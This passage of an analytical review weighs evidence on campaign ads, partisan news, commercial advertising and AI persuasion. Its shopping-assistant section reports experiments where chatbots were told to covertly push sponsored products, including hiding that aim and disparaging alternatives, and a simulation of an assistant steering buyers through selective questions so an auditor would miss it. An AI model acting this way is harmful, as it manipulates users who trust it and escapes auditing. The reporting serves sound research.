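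However, 59 experiments were too few to establish that all ads work about equally well. The estimated spread of true effects on vote choice was 2 pp, nearly three times the average effect, although the researchers could not rule out that all of it was due to chance. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a larger archive of 146 experiments, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The archive came from Swayable, a technology company that tests ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. Swayable shared every test of a candidate video from the 2018 and 2020 elections, whatever the result. With this much data, Hewitt and colleagues could subtract the variation that chance would produce and estimate how much the ads' effects differed.

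| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Spread of true effects (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

*Points on a 0 to 100 scale of how likely people said they were to vote for the candidate, measured immediately.*

The 2018 average is the least reliable, partly because people who watched the placebo were more likely to give no opinion and so drop out of the comparison. The presidential average is close to the 0.7 percentage points that Coppock and colleagues found with different respondents, ads and questions. A complete record of ad tests therefore contains mostly small, positive effects, with no hidden group of very powerful ads. If effects on the presidential race follow a bell curve, an ad in the top 2% or so would still move people by only about 1.5 points. The best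 presidential ads would therefore not do far better than the average one, unlike the best nudges in the nudge units' record.

It was hard to predict which ads would work better. Research assistants rated each video on features that academics and campaign professionals consider important, such as tone, messenger, emotional appeal and whether it gave new facts. Almost none of these features consistently predicted success across different kinds of election. Pushier ads did better in both sets of 2020 elections, but only on favourability.

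Campaigns can still gain votes by testing their ads. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a US Senate campaign that makes several ads, tests them on survey respondents and broadcasts the one that performs best. They assumed that untested ads would win one vote for every $200 spent. With $5 million, a campaign would win about 15,000 votes on top of the 25,000 expected without testing, while one with $1 million would win about 1,600 on top of 5,000. The best strategy was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing ads.

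These gains depend on an ad that is 50% better than average in a survey also being 50% better on television, which nobody has checked. If that holds, AI would help campaigns mainly by making the variants cheaper to produce, since the simulation uses a cost of $15,000 for each new ad. Campaigns would still have to pay for testing, because every variant needs its own respondents.

### Whole campaigns online

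These experiments mostly measured the effect of one more ad or visit in a campaign already full of them. Mark Mellman, a Democratic pollster, compared this to a diet study in which "one group ate a single potato chip, the other had none". Two large experiments from the 2020 presidential election address this objection by varying people's exposure to weeks or months of advertising.

Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an $8.9 million programme of online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. The left-leaning organisation Acronym ran it for eight months in five battleground states, targeting moderates who seemed persuadable. The analysis covers about 1.7 million people whom Acronym tried to reach and 288,000 whom it deliberately left out. Facebook could identify about 60% of the first group, and those people were served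 an average of 754 ads each. Many probably paid little attention. About half the videos played for two seconds or more, and people clicked on 1% of the promoted news stories.

The researchers could see from public records who had voted, but not for whom. The programme's estimated effect on overall turnout was −0.06 percentage points (interval −0.30 to 0.17). It raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. Among a million people split evenly between the two groups, 2,000 more Biden leaners and 1,500 fewer Trump leaners would vote.

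This difference of 0.7 pp was barely statistically significant. After seeing data on early voting, the researchers chose to compare people by their estimated support for Trump. They had planned to use party registration, but it was missing for most of the sample. Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced the results. When they used a machine-learning method instead, they found larger effects, including a significant one on overall turnout, and thought the choice of method probably explained the discrepancy. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that Russia's $150,000 of Facebook ads could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election.

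In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and removed ads. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to recruit 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political ads in some participants' feeds with other ads. Participants knew that their feeds might change but not that the changes involved ads. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week, and the most exposed 1% saw 175 or more.

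Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, campaign donations, turnout, opinions of Trump or votes. Most estimates were precise. For example, the results ruled out an effect of more than 0.024 standard deviations on how favourably people saw Trump.

The study was less conclusive about votes. The platforms mostly showed Democratic ads to Democrats and Republican ads to Republicans, so each party's ads could have helped its own candidate without changing the overall result. Allcott and colleagues therefore also calculated how much the ads helped the party whose supporters saw them. They estimated a gain of 2 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2, where one person switching from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes. This is consistent with no effect, but also with an effect well worth the roughly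 $1.40 per person that the parties had spent.

The ads were also a weak test of persuasion, because few of them tried to persuade. Among presidential ads on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and 26% aimed to change people's minds. The platforms showed fewer political ads to undecided voters than to people who had already decided. The experiment therefore hardly tested what would happen if an actor used the same feeds to argue with undecided voters or the other side's supporters.

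Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online ads for Democrats using real votes rather than surveys. They randomised which precincts received the ads, which were viewed more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the party's share of the vote.

A reasonable starting estimate for the effect of a late message in a US presidential race is 0.8 percentage points among people who have just watched it, and close to zero by the time they vote. A forecast that AI messages will shift such a race by several points needs evidence that they are much more persuasive than professional ads and that their effects last longer.

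### Why the effects are small

Kalla and Broockman attribute the weak effects to four features of general elections. Most voters can already tell which candidate they prefer from the party label on the ballot, and fewer voters than in the past hold views that conflict with their party's. By the last weeks, voters have also learned what they want to know about the candidates from the news. They hear competing arguments, which weakens any message that works by drawing attention to one consideration. Any effect of earlier messages has usually faded.

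Two effective campaigns cancelling each other out can't explain the results of experiments that randomise individuals, because the opponent's ads reach the treated and untreated groups alike and so can't hide a difference between them. For canvassing at least, the explanation also can't be that voters had already heard too many similar appeals for one more to matter, since most had received no other visit from someone trying to change their vote.

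It is harder to tell how much of the resistance comes from party loyalty and how much from familiarity with the candidates, because primaries lack party labels but also tend to have less well-known candidates. In North Carolina, Working America's canvassers left leaflets about two other races. The leaflets raised support by 0.18 SD in a non-partisan state supreme court race and by 0.07 SD in the governor's race. Either party loyalty or familiarity could explain the smaller effect in the governor's race, but the gap between the two figures is within the margin of error.

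Broockman and Kalla tried to separate the explanations during the 2020 presidential campaign, in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* In survey experiments, they gave voters different statements about the two candidates. Information about Biden, whom voters knew less about, was more persuasive than information about Trump. Party loyalty alone would not predict this difference, since voters had the same loyalties whichever candidate a statement described. Hewitt and colleagues' results are also consistent with prior knowledge limiting persuasion, because ads had larger effects in lower-level races than in the presidential race of the same year.

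Other results fit less well. Coppock and colleagues found that the same ad worked about equally well whenever they showed it. Ads moved opinion slightly more in the general election than in the primaries, but that difference was not significant. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, effects on favourability shrank as election day approached, but effects on vote choice did not. Both used survey experiments that measured opinion straight after the ad, so late ads may still have a brief effect that is gone before a field experiment can measure it.

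If voters are hard to persuade mainly because of party loyalty, a more persuasive AI system would gain little. If they resist mainly because campaigns tell them nothing new, an AI system that can supply relevant facts for as long as someone keeps asking might do considerably better than a 30-second ad. Later experiments on conversations about candidates provide evidence on this question. The evidence so far suggests that campaign persuasion works best on little-known candidates and questions without a party label, and that it has to come shortly before people vote. Local elections, primaries and referendums are therefore more vulnerable to it than a presidential race.

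### Partisan news

Research on cable news has found larger effects than research on ads. Ads interrupt what people have chosen to watch, whereas people choose to watch a partisan news channel, often for hours a week, and its coverage determines which stories they hear about at all.

In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared American towns where cable companies had added Fox News, a conservative channel launched in 1996, with similar towns where cable did not yet carry it. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with the channel. Only some residents watched it, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on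 how they counted the audience.

Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu's *Bias in Cable News* (2017) used another source of chance variation in cable television, Fox News's channel number. Channels with lower numbers get more viewers, and Fox's number varied from place to place for reasons unrelated to local politics. Where its number led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 pp higher.

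Neither study was randomised, so both could be wrong if Fox's availability or channel number was related to local politics in a way the researchers missed. The estimates for viewers also range widely because they depend heavily on knowing who watched. But even the lower figure of 3% is well above the average effect of late campaign contact, which was under 1 pp for both personal contact and ads.

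In a field experiment in September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid a random group of regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch its more liberal rival CNN instead, for up to seven hours a week. After a month, the viewers gave less conservative answers than the control group on several subjects, including public health and what a Democratic government would do. Aggarwal and colleagues cite the result as evidence that people's choice of news can powerfully affect their attitudes. Most of these viewers were committed partisans in the middle of a presidential campaign, the people whom ads and canvassers affect least.

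The closest AI parallel is a chatbot that people consult every day about the news, because its provider also controls which facts they see. The comparison suggests that estimates from ads would be too low for a chatbot whose provider slants its answers over months, and that the effect may depend on people continuing to use it. When the payments stopped, most of the Fox viewers went back to Fox, and the changes in their views faded.

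## Commercial advertising

Companies judge their ads partly by elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when a brand advertises 1% more. *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (Sethuraman, Tellis and Briesch, 2011) averaged 872 estimates from 57 studies and found an elasticity of 0.12, down from 0.22 in a similar 1984 analysis. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) applied one method to 288 large American brands of packaged goods, such as soft drinks, and found a median of 0.014 and an average of 0.023.

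The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because the 0.12 figure counts only sales in the same period as the advertising, while Shapiro and colleagues also counted later sales. The older long-term average is 0.24, about ten times their estimate.

### What an elasticity is worth

The median brand in the study had sales of about $341 million a year and spent $10.5 million on television ads, so 1% more advertising would cost $105,000. With an elasticity of 0.24, sales would rise by about $818,000. If the manufacturer keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales before paying for the ads, it would earn $245,000, more than twice the cost of the extra ads. With an elasticity of 0.014, sales would rise by $48,000 and the manufacturer would earn $14,000, losing about $91,000 on the extra ads.

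Shapiro and colleagues started with the 500 best-selling brands in shop-scanner data for 2010 to 2014 and kept every one they could match to records of television ads. About 26% of the estimates were significantly positive, 7% were significantly negative, and the other two thirds were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fixing the brands and the main method in advance prevents publication bias, because negative and unclear results stay in the average. It also stops researchers from trying other statistical models until the sign changes.

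The rule does not protect against a method that is wrong for every brand, and the study was not a randomised experiment. It relied on partly accidental differences in how many of a brand's ads each city saw in a given week, which arise because advertisers buy as much as 80% of airtime well in advance and often in bulk. Shapiro and colleagues compared each store's sales with its usual level for the season, after allowing for national trends. Without these adjustments, the median elasticity was 0.030, twice as large. When they instead compared counties on either side of a border between two television markets, the median was 0.0136, almost the same as with the adjustments.

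Randomised experiments from the 1980s, which sent different ads to different households by cable, found an average of 0.05 for established products. That is about double the new average but far below the published consensus.

Estimates in the older literature also shrink after correction for publication bias. *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness* (Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch, 2025) collected 538 published and unpublished estimates, with simple averages of 0.09 in the short term and 0.14 in the long term. A regression like those used on the nudge data reduced these to 0.0008 and 0.03. The corrected long-term average is based on only 42 estimates, and its standard error is as large as the average itself. Still, it agrees with Shapiro and colleagues' average, which came from different data and a different method. The unpublished papers reported slightly larger effects than the published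 ones, so some of the selection probably happens before a paper reaches a journal.

### Why a company can't see whether its ads work

Even large companies that run experiments struggle to measure the return on their advertising precisely. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) examined 25 experiments in which big US retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online ads. Most of the campaigns reached hundreds of thousands or millions of people, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, according to the version published in 2015, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*.

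Returns to advertising are hard to measure because most people buy nothing from a given shop in a two-week period, and a few spend a lot. In a typical retail campaign, based on the medians of these experiments, the average person spends $7 over two weeks, with a standard deviation (SD) of $75. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each dollar of sales. A 25% return therefore requires 17.5 cents of extra profit, or 35 cents of extra sales. This is a 5% rise in sales but only 0.0047 SD.

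With a million people in each group, the standard error of the difference in sales is $75 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000), or about 10.6 cents. The 35-cent effect is 3.3 times that, large enough to detect reliably. With 100,000 people in each group, the standard error is 33.5 cents, and the effect would go undetected about three times in four.

So far the test has only established that the campaign did something. To break even, it must raise sales by 28 cents per person, so the difference between a 25% return and no profit at all is 7 cents. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed:

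| What the retailer wants to tell apart | Difference in sales per person | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 25% return and ads that do nothing | 35 cents | 2 million |
| A 25% return and breaking even | 7 cents | 50 million |
| A 10% return and breaking even | 2.8 cents | 310 million |

*People in both groups together, for a difference of 3.3 standard errors.*

The number in the last row is close to the population of the United States. Only three of the 25 real experiments could reliably distinguish a campaign with a 50% return from one that broke even.

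### Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't

Companies that do not run experiments often compare the purchases of people who saw an ad with those of people who did not. This can overstate the ad's effect, because advertisers aim ads at likely buyers. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 2008, the president of comScore, which supplies data to advertisers, called the comparison "straightforward" and reported a 300% improvement among people who had seen ads. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra purchase, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see it were already one percentage point more likely to buy than everyone else, that difference would be 60 times the ad's effect.

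eBay found a particularly clear case by turning off its own ads. It had been paying search engines to show an ad to people who searched for its name. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report that these ads had no measurable short-term benefit. When eBay stopped buying them on Microsoft's MSN but kept them on Google, total clicks from MSN to eBay fell by 5.6%, even before Blake and colleagues adjusted for the season. Most people who would have clicked on the ad evidently clicked on the free link to eBay instead. A comparison of those who clicked with those who did not would have credited the ad with their purchases.

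Ads on other search terms influenced people who were new to eBay or rarely used it. But eBay spent most of the money on ads to frequent users, who would have bought anyway, so the average return was negative.

Better data and statistics don't solve the problem, at least on Facebook. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (*Close Enough?*, 2022) took 663 randomised experiments that advertisers had run there, typically with about 7 million people each. They then ignored the control groups and tried to reproduce the experimental results by comparing people who had seen the ads with people who had not. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own predictions of how likely they were to respond.

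In the experiments, the median campaign raised purchases by 5%. Matching people who had similar chances of seeing the ad gave a median estimate of 64%. A newer machine-learning method gave 24%, still almost five times the experimental result. For visits to a web page, the experimental median was 29%, while matching gave 173% and machine learning gave 83%. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an automated auction each time it can show someone an ad, and it does not keep all the information that decided the winner.

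Claims about AI could easily contain the same error. People who use a chatbot a lot, or who follow its advice, differ from those who don't, and a company studying its users from outside is unlikely to know more about them than Facebook did.

### Why firms still pay

Some of the heavy spending on ads makes sense despite their small effects, because a very small effect can be profitable when reaching a person costs a few cents. The retailer above breaks even with an effect of 0.0037 SD, which is far smaller than the effects psychologists usually study. On Shapiro and colleagues' central estimates, and assuming a 30% margin, about a third of the brands made more money with their television ads than they would have without any.

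For more than 80% of brands, advertising in a typical week cost more than it earned. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may overspend because they learned from inflated studies that advertising works, or because they fear for their jobs if they show that their own campaigns failed. Their conversations with managers supported both explanations. Lewis and Rao's arithmetic helps explain why such mistakes persist, since a firm that overspends gets no clear signal of it. They found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent very different amounts. The fact that advertisers or propagandists are willing to pay for influence is therefore poor evidence that it works.

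Ads may also work much better for things people do not already know. Nearly all the brands in the television study were established, and Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not hold for small firms or new products. Korkames and colleagues found elasticities about 0.02 to 0.03 higher for products in the growth phase than for others, and higher again for internet ads. In the most favourable conditions, such as online ads for new entertainment in the United States, the corrected estimates approached 0.10. Similarly, election campaigns move more votes for little-known candidates.

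For a familiar product, a 5% rise in purchases, as in the Facebook experiments, is a reasonable estimate. If 2% of people would have bought the product anyway, 2.1% buy it after the campaign, which is one more buyer per thousand people. The advertisers in those experiments had chosen to run them, so the figure may not describe the average advertiser.

### Shopping assistants that promote sponsored products

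People can ignore an ad, but they ask a shopping assistant for advice and expect it to be on their side. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effects of an assistant that isn't on the shopper's side. The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each participant chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, believing that they would receive it. The software randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books that each person saw.

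Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One group's chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The other chatbots had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, while another group's chatbot had instructions to hide its attempts to persuade.

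| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot, hiding its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

*About 400 people per row. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.*

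If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Neither talking to a chatbot by itself nor putting a book first made much difference. When the user still has to make the choice, an assistant's first suggestion evidently has a much weaker effect than a true default. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34 percentage points to the share who chose a sponsored book, with no significant differences between the five models.

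Only 22% of people with the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias, as did 15% of those whose chatbot hid its aim. Those who noticed bias could usually name a promoted book. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims. They mostly gave sponsored books warmer and longer descriptions, while adding caveats to the others or dismissing them in a few flat words. Disparaging the alternatives was more closely linked to success than praising the sponsored book, although the study did not randomise these tactics.

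Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are not enough. More than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book, but the study's estimate of how much labels help is imprecise. The 5.7-point drop was not significant, and a rough interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers also recruited the group with labels about two weeks after the group without them, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment.

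The 34 points and the 5% from Facebook are not directly comparable, so they do not show that chatbots are vastly better than ads. The Facebook experiments measured whether people bought something at all. Salvi and colleagues' participants had already agreed to take a book, and at each search the chatbot received the five closest matches to a request, one of them sponsored. The chatbot only had to influence the choice among similar books, at no cost to the reader.

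The participants also seem to have cared little about their choice. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet when the researchers offered $1 in place of the chosen book, only 30% to 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the chatbots produced real conviction, since people who had been steered valued their books as much as anyone else did. But these results would also be expected if most people were nearly indifferent, and indifferent people are easy to steer. The researchers had predicted that the chatbots would make more people keep their books, but the chatbots did not.

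A more cautious estimate for a cheap purchase counts only people who chose a sponsored book and then kept it rather than take the dollar. Assuming about 35% of people kept their book whether or not it was sponsored, these were 21% of people with the persuading chatbot and 9% of those with the neutral one, a difference of 12 points. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, but barely changed in the search group.

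The effect would probably be even smaller for real purchases, because shoppers would be spending their own money and could read reviews elsewhere, return the product or buy nothing. The researchers had asked participants not to look books up online. But a real seller could promote products that suit the customer instead of random ones, which might increase the effect. Repeated use might build trust in the assistant or make people wary of it, and a single 11-minute session can't show which. A field experiment would have to count completed purchases and returns, and include people who left without buying.

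A platform might be able to steer customers without a persuasive chatbot. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates an assistant that influences people only through the questions it asks. For example, a sponsored laptop has the best battery life, but a customer cares more about weight. The assistant asks about battery life and never mentions weight. The customer answers honestly, and a separate program that has no information about sponsorship recommends the sponsored laptop. An auditor who checked only the final recommendation would find that it followed from the customer's answers. The test involved no human shoppers, so it doesn't measure how often this would work on people.

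## Messages tailored to the individual

Personalisation means tailoring a message to data about its recipient. Political campaigners call it microtargeting. It helps only if people differ in what persuades them. Coppock and colleagues found that the same campaign ads had similar effects on Republicans, Democrats and independents, which suggests microtargeting may not help much, though party is only one of many things a persuader might know about someone.

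### Cambridge Analytica

The idea that personal data makes people easy to persuade became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes how the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at winning over voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The method was to infer people's personality traits from their online behaviour and personal data, then write messages to suit each person.

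After a three-year investigation that reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), found that Cambridge Analytica and its affiliate SCL Elections had bought commercial data, by one estimate over 130 billion data points, mainly about American voters. They combined this with data derived from Facebook. But they built their models mostly with off-the-shelf tools, and some of their own staff were worried about the leadership's public statements about the company's influence.

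The ICO also found that the company had no role in Britain's EU referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from the party UKIP. The claim that it worked on the referendum is still repeated, including in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which lists the Vote Leave campaign among the company's jobs. The ICO was investigating how the company handled data, so it did not measure whether the ads changed any votes. Cambridge Analytica's fame therefore rests on its own sales claims, which a threat model should give no weight.

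### Personality-matched ads

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provided better evidence. Facebook let advertisers target people who had liked particular pages, but not people with particular personalities. An existing database linked millions of users' likes to their scores on a personality questionnaire. Introverts, for example, were more likely to like "Stargate", and extraverts were more likely to like "Making People Laugh".

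In the first of three experiments, the researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to women in both groups, with some ads written for introverts and others for extraverts. The ads reached 3.1 million people, who made 390 purchases. People who saw an ad that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched one. They made 151 purchases per million people, compared with 98 per million for the mismatched ads, which is one extra purchase for every 19,000 people who saw a matching ad.

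All but the third experiment compared matching ads with mismatched ones, so part of the difference could come from the mismatched ads putting people off. The third, for a mobile game, compared a tailored ad with the company's ordinary one. The tailored ad led 0.37% of people to install the game and the ordinary one 0.32%, a difference of one installation per 2,000 people. Because this experiment tested only one ad of each kind, the tailored ad may have done better for reasons other than the tailoring, although Matz and colleagues give some evidence against this.

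Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a more basic objection in a letter to *PNAS*, which had published the study. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform then decides who in that audience sees each ad, favouring people it predicts will respond rather than choosing at random. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people, and a difference in sales may come from the people rather than the ads.

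The published counts give some reason to take this seriously. The second experiment advertised a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. In the low-openness audience, the matching ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched ad only 8,926. The whole effect also came from this audience, where the installation rate was 0.96% for the matching ad and 0.41% for the mismatched one. In the high-openness audience, the two ads reached similar numbers of people, and about 0.5% installed the app with either ad. The low-openness audience was therefore not split evenly at random between the ads, though the imbalance might only reflect what Facebook charged for each.

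In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but thought them unlikely to explain these results. Their argument has some force, because an ad that reached keener customers everywhere would have sold more in both audiences, which would not look like a benefit of matching. Delivery could explain the results only if Facebook found better prospects for the matching ad in particular, but a system that learns who responds to each ad might do that. *The A-B Test Deception* describes the same problem in platforms' tools for running ad experiments, which can also deliver each ad to its own optimised mix of users.

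Matching may well have worked in these campaigns, but the 1.54 figure is not a clean estimate of the effect. Purchases were also so rare that even a large ratio means very few additional buyers.

### Tailoring against the best single message

Tailoring is worth the trouble only if it beats the simpler strategy that Hewitt and colleagues simulated, which is to test several ads and show everyone the winner. Ben Tappin and colleagues compared tailoring with simpler strategies in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They tested a set of policy ads on survey respondents and used machine learning to work out which ad did best with which kind of person. They then showed new respondents either an ad chosen this way or one chosen by a simpler strategy, such as picking the best ad overall.

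When all the ads were about the same policy, tailoring outperformed the alternatives by an average of 70% or more. But most of this advantage came from one of the two policies, and there was no sign that using more than one personal characteristic helped. The advantage was smaller when the researchers used tailoring to choose which policy to raise with each person.

This is the best evidence that microtargeting can work, but the 70% improvement is relative to a small effect. If the best single ad moves opinion by 2 percentage points, a 70% improvement raises that to 3.4 points. The gain also came from testing the ads on real people beforehand. A language model that only has a person's age, education and party has to guess what will appeal to them.

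### What personal data adds to a language model

The largest headline figure for AI comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a debate experiment led by Francesco Salvi. In the experiment, 900 people debated a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents, human and AI, had basic personal data about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with these data had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without them. PsyPost went further in its headline, *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality*.

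Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a person has an even chance of moving towards a human opponent, the odds are 1. Odds 81% higher are 1.81, which is a probability of 1.81 ÷ 2.81, or 64%. This is an increase of 14 percentage points, or a bit over a quarter. If only 10% of people would have moved towards the human, the same odds ratio raises this to about 17%. The estimate was imprecise, with an interval from 26% to 161% for the increase in odds. Starting from an even chance, this gives a probability of 56% to 72%.

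The figure also compares an AI that had personal data with people who didn't, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 has as a debater. GPT-4 without the data was not significantly more persuasive than a human, which hints that the data helped. But the difference between a significant and a non-significant result can easily be due to chance. Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing the same model with and without the data, in a sample large enough to measure the difference.

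Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made this comparison in an experiment. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. In one condition, the researchers gave it up to nine facts about the reader. In another, they gave it none, and it wrote the best message it could. In a third, they gave it false information about the reader.

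| Issue | No personal data | Correct data | False data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

*Change in support compared with people who read no message, in percentage points.*

Tailored messages did worse on average than untailored ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. A rough interval runs from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely. Each extra fact about the reader added 0.13 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may inaccurately represent what particular groups believe, or may reduce everyone in a group to a stereotype.

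The false-data condition also shows that comparing matched with mismatched messages can mislead. Correctly tailored messages were about 1.55 times as persuasive as wrongly tailored ones, but the message written with no data was more persuasive than either. Without the no-data result, personalisation would appear to raise persuasion by about half. The ratio is almost the same as in the beauty campaign, but the close agreement is a coincidence, and with this sample the difference between correctly and wrongly tailored messages could be due to chance.

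*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found no clear advantage for tailored messages or for conversation. In two experiments with about 1,850 Americans each, one on immigration and one on schools, GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view with a generic message, a tailored message or one of two kinds of short conversation. The researchers had predicted that the tailored message would beat the generic one and that the conversations would beat both. The effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, and the experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points.

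Both teams would have missed a smaller benefit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) provides the most precise estimate. In its very large experiments on 707 political issues, personalisation increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points. The researchers personalised in several ways, including giving the model the person's details in its instructions and training it on personalised data. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.43 points is 0.017 SD, and a simple comparison would need about 53,000 people per group to detect it reliably. Argyle and colleagues' null result is therefore consistent with this small positive one.

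Some studies report bigger benefits, but several of them rely on people's ratings of how persuasive a message seems, which are a poor substitute for measuring opinions. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* builds on a finding that people rate political ads as more persuasive when the ads suit their personality, and it again compares matching ads with mismatched ones. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, people who read a tailored message were slightly more likely to think it would appeal to someone like them, but their own opinions moved no further. In 2024, Sandra Matz and another team had ChatGPT write messages matched to people's personalities. They found effects on how much people were willing to pay as well as on ratings, so the evidence is more mixed for consumer products than for politics.

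For a political message or conversation in a single sitting, the estimate to use is 0.43 points. If opinions are centred on the midpoint of the scale, a shift of that size would move about seven people in a thousand from one side to the other, provided they all paid attention.

### Does it take longer than one session?

All of these experiments gave the persuader a short profile and one chance to use it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most studies in the field are one-off tests, often of a single static message. A chatbot with access to months of conversation has far more information about someone than their age and party. The conversations may show which arguments they rejected, whom they trust and what is worrying them this week.

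*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group and a profile based on a long questionnaire for another. For the control group, it started afresh each day. People in the first two groups clearly noticed that the chatbot was tailoring its responses to them.

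Personalisation made little difference to most outcomes. Over the days, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful. Neither form of personalisation made people feel closer to it than the control group did, or accept more of its bad suggestions in a test at the end. People said they became more willing to follow its advice over time, but those with a personalised chatbot started out 0.35 to 0.41 SD less willing than the control group and had not fully caught up by the fifth day.

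That initial reluctance can't be a reaction to being remembered, at least in the memory group, because the model had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues think the instructions on how to personalise may have changed the model's behaviour. The growth in closeness is also hard to interpret, because every participant used a chatbot and the analysis covers only those who finished all five sessions.

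Two results point the other way. In the final test, people in the memory group accepted more of the chatbot's *plausible* suggestions than the control group did (0.17 SD), and the number of personal details they revealed rose faster from day to day. Both results come from exploratory analyses that didn't correct for the many outcomes tested, so they need to be confirmed. If the second one holds, a chatbot that remembers people would learn more about them, which would give it more to remember. An earlier long-term trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, as summarised by Akbulut and colleagues, found that access to past chats didn't make an AI more likeable but did make people see it more as a friend than a tool.

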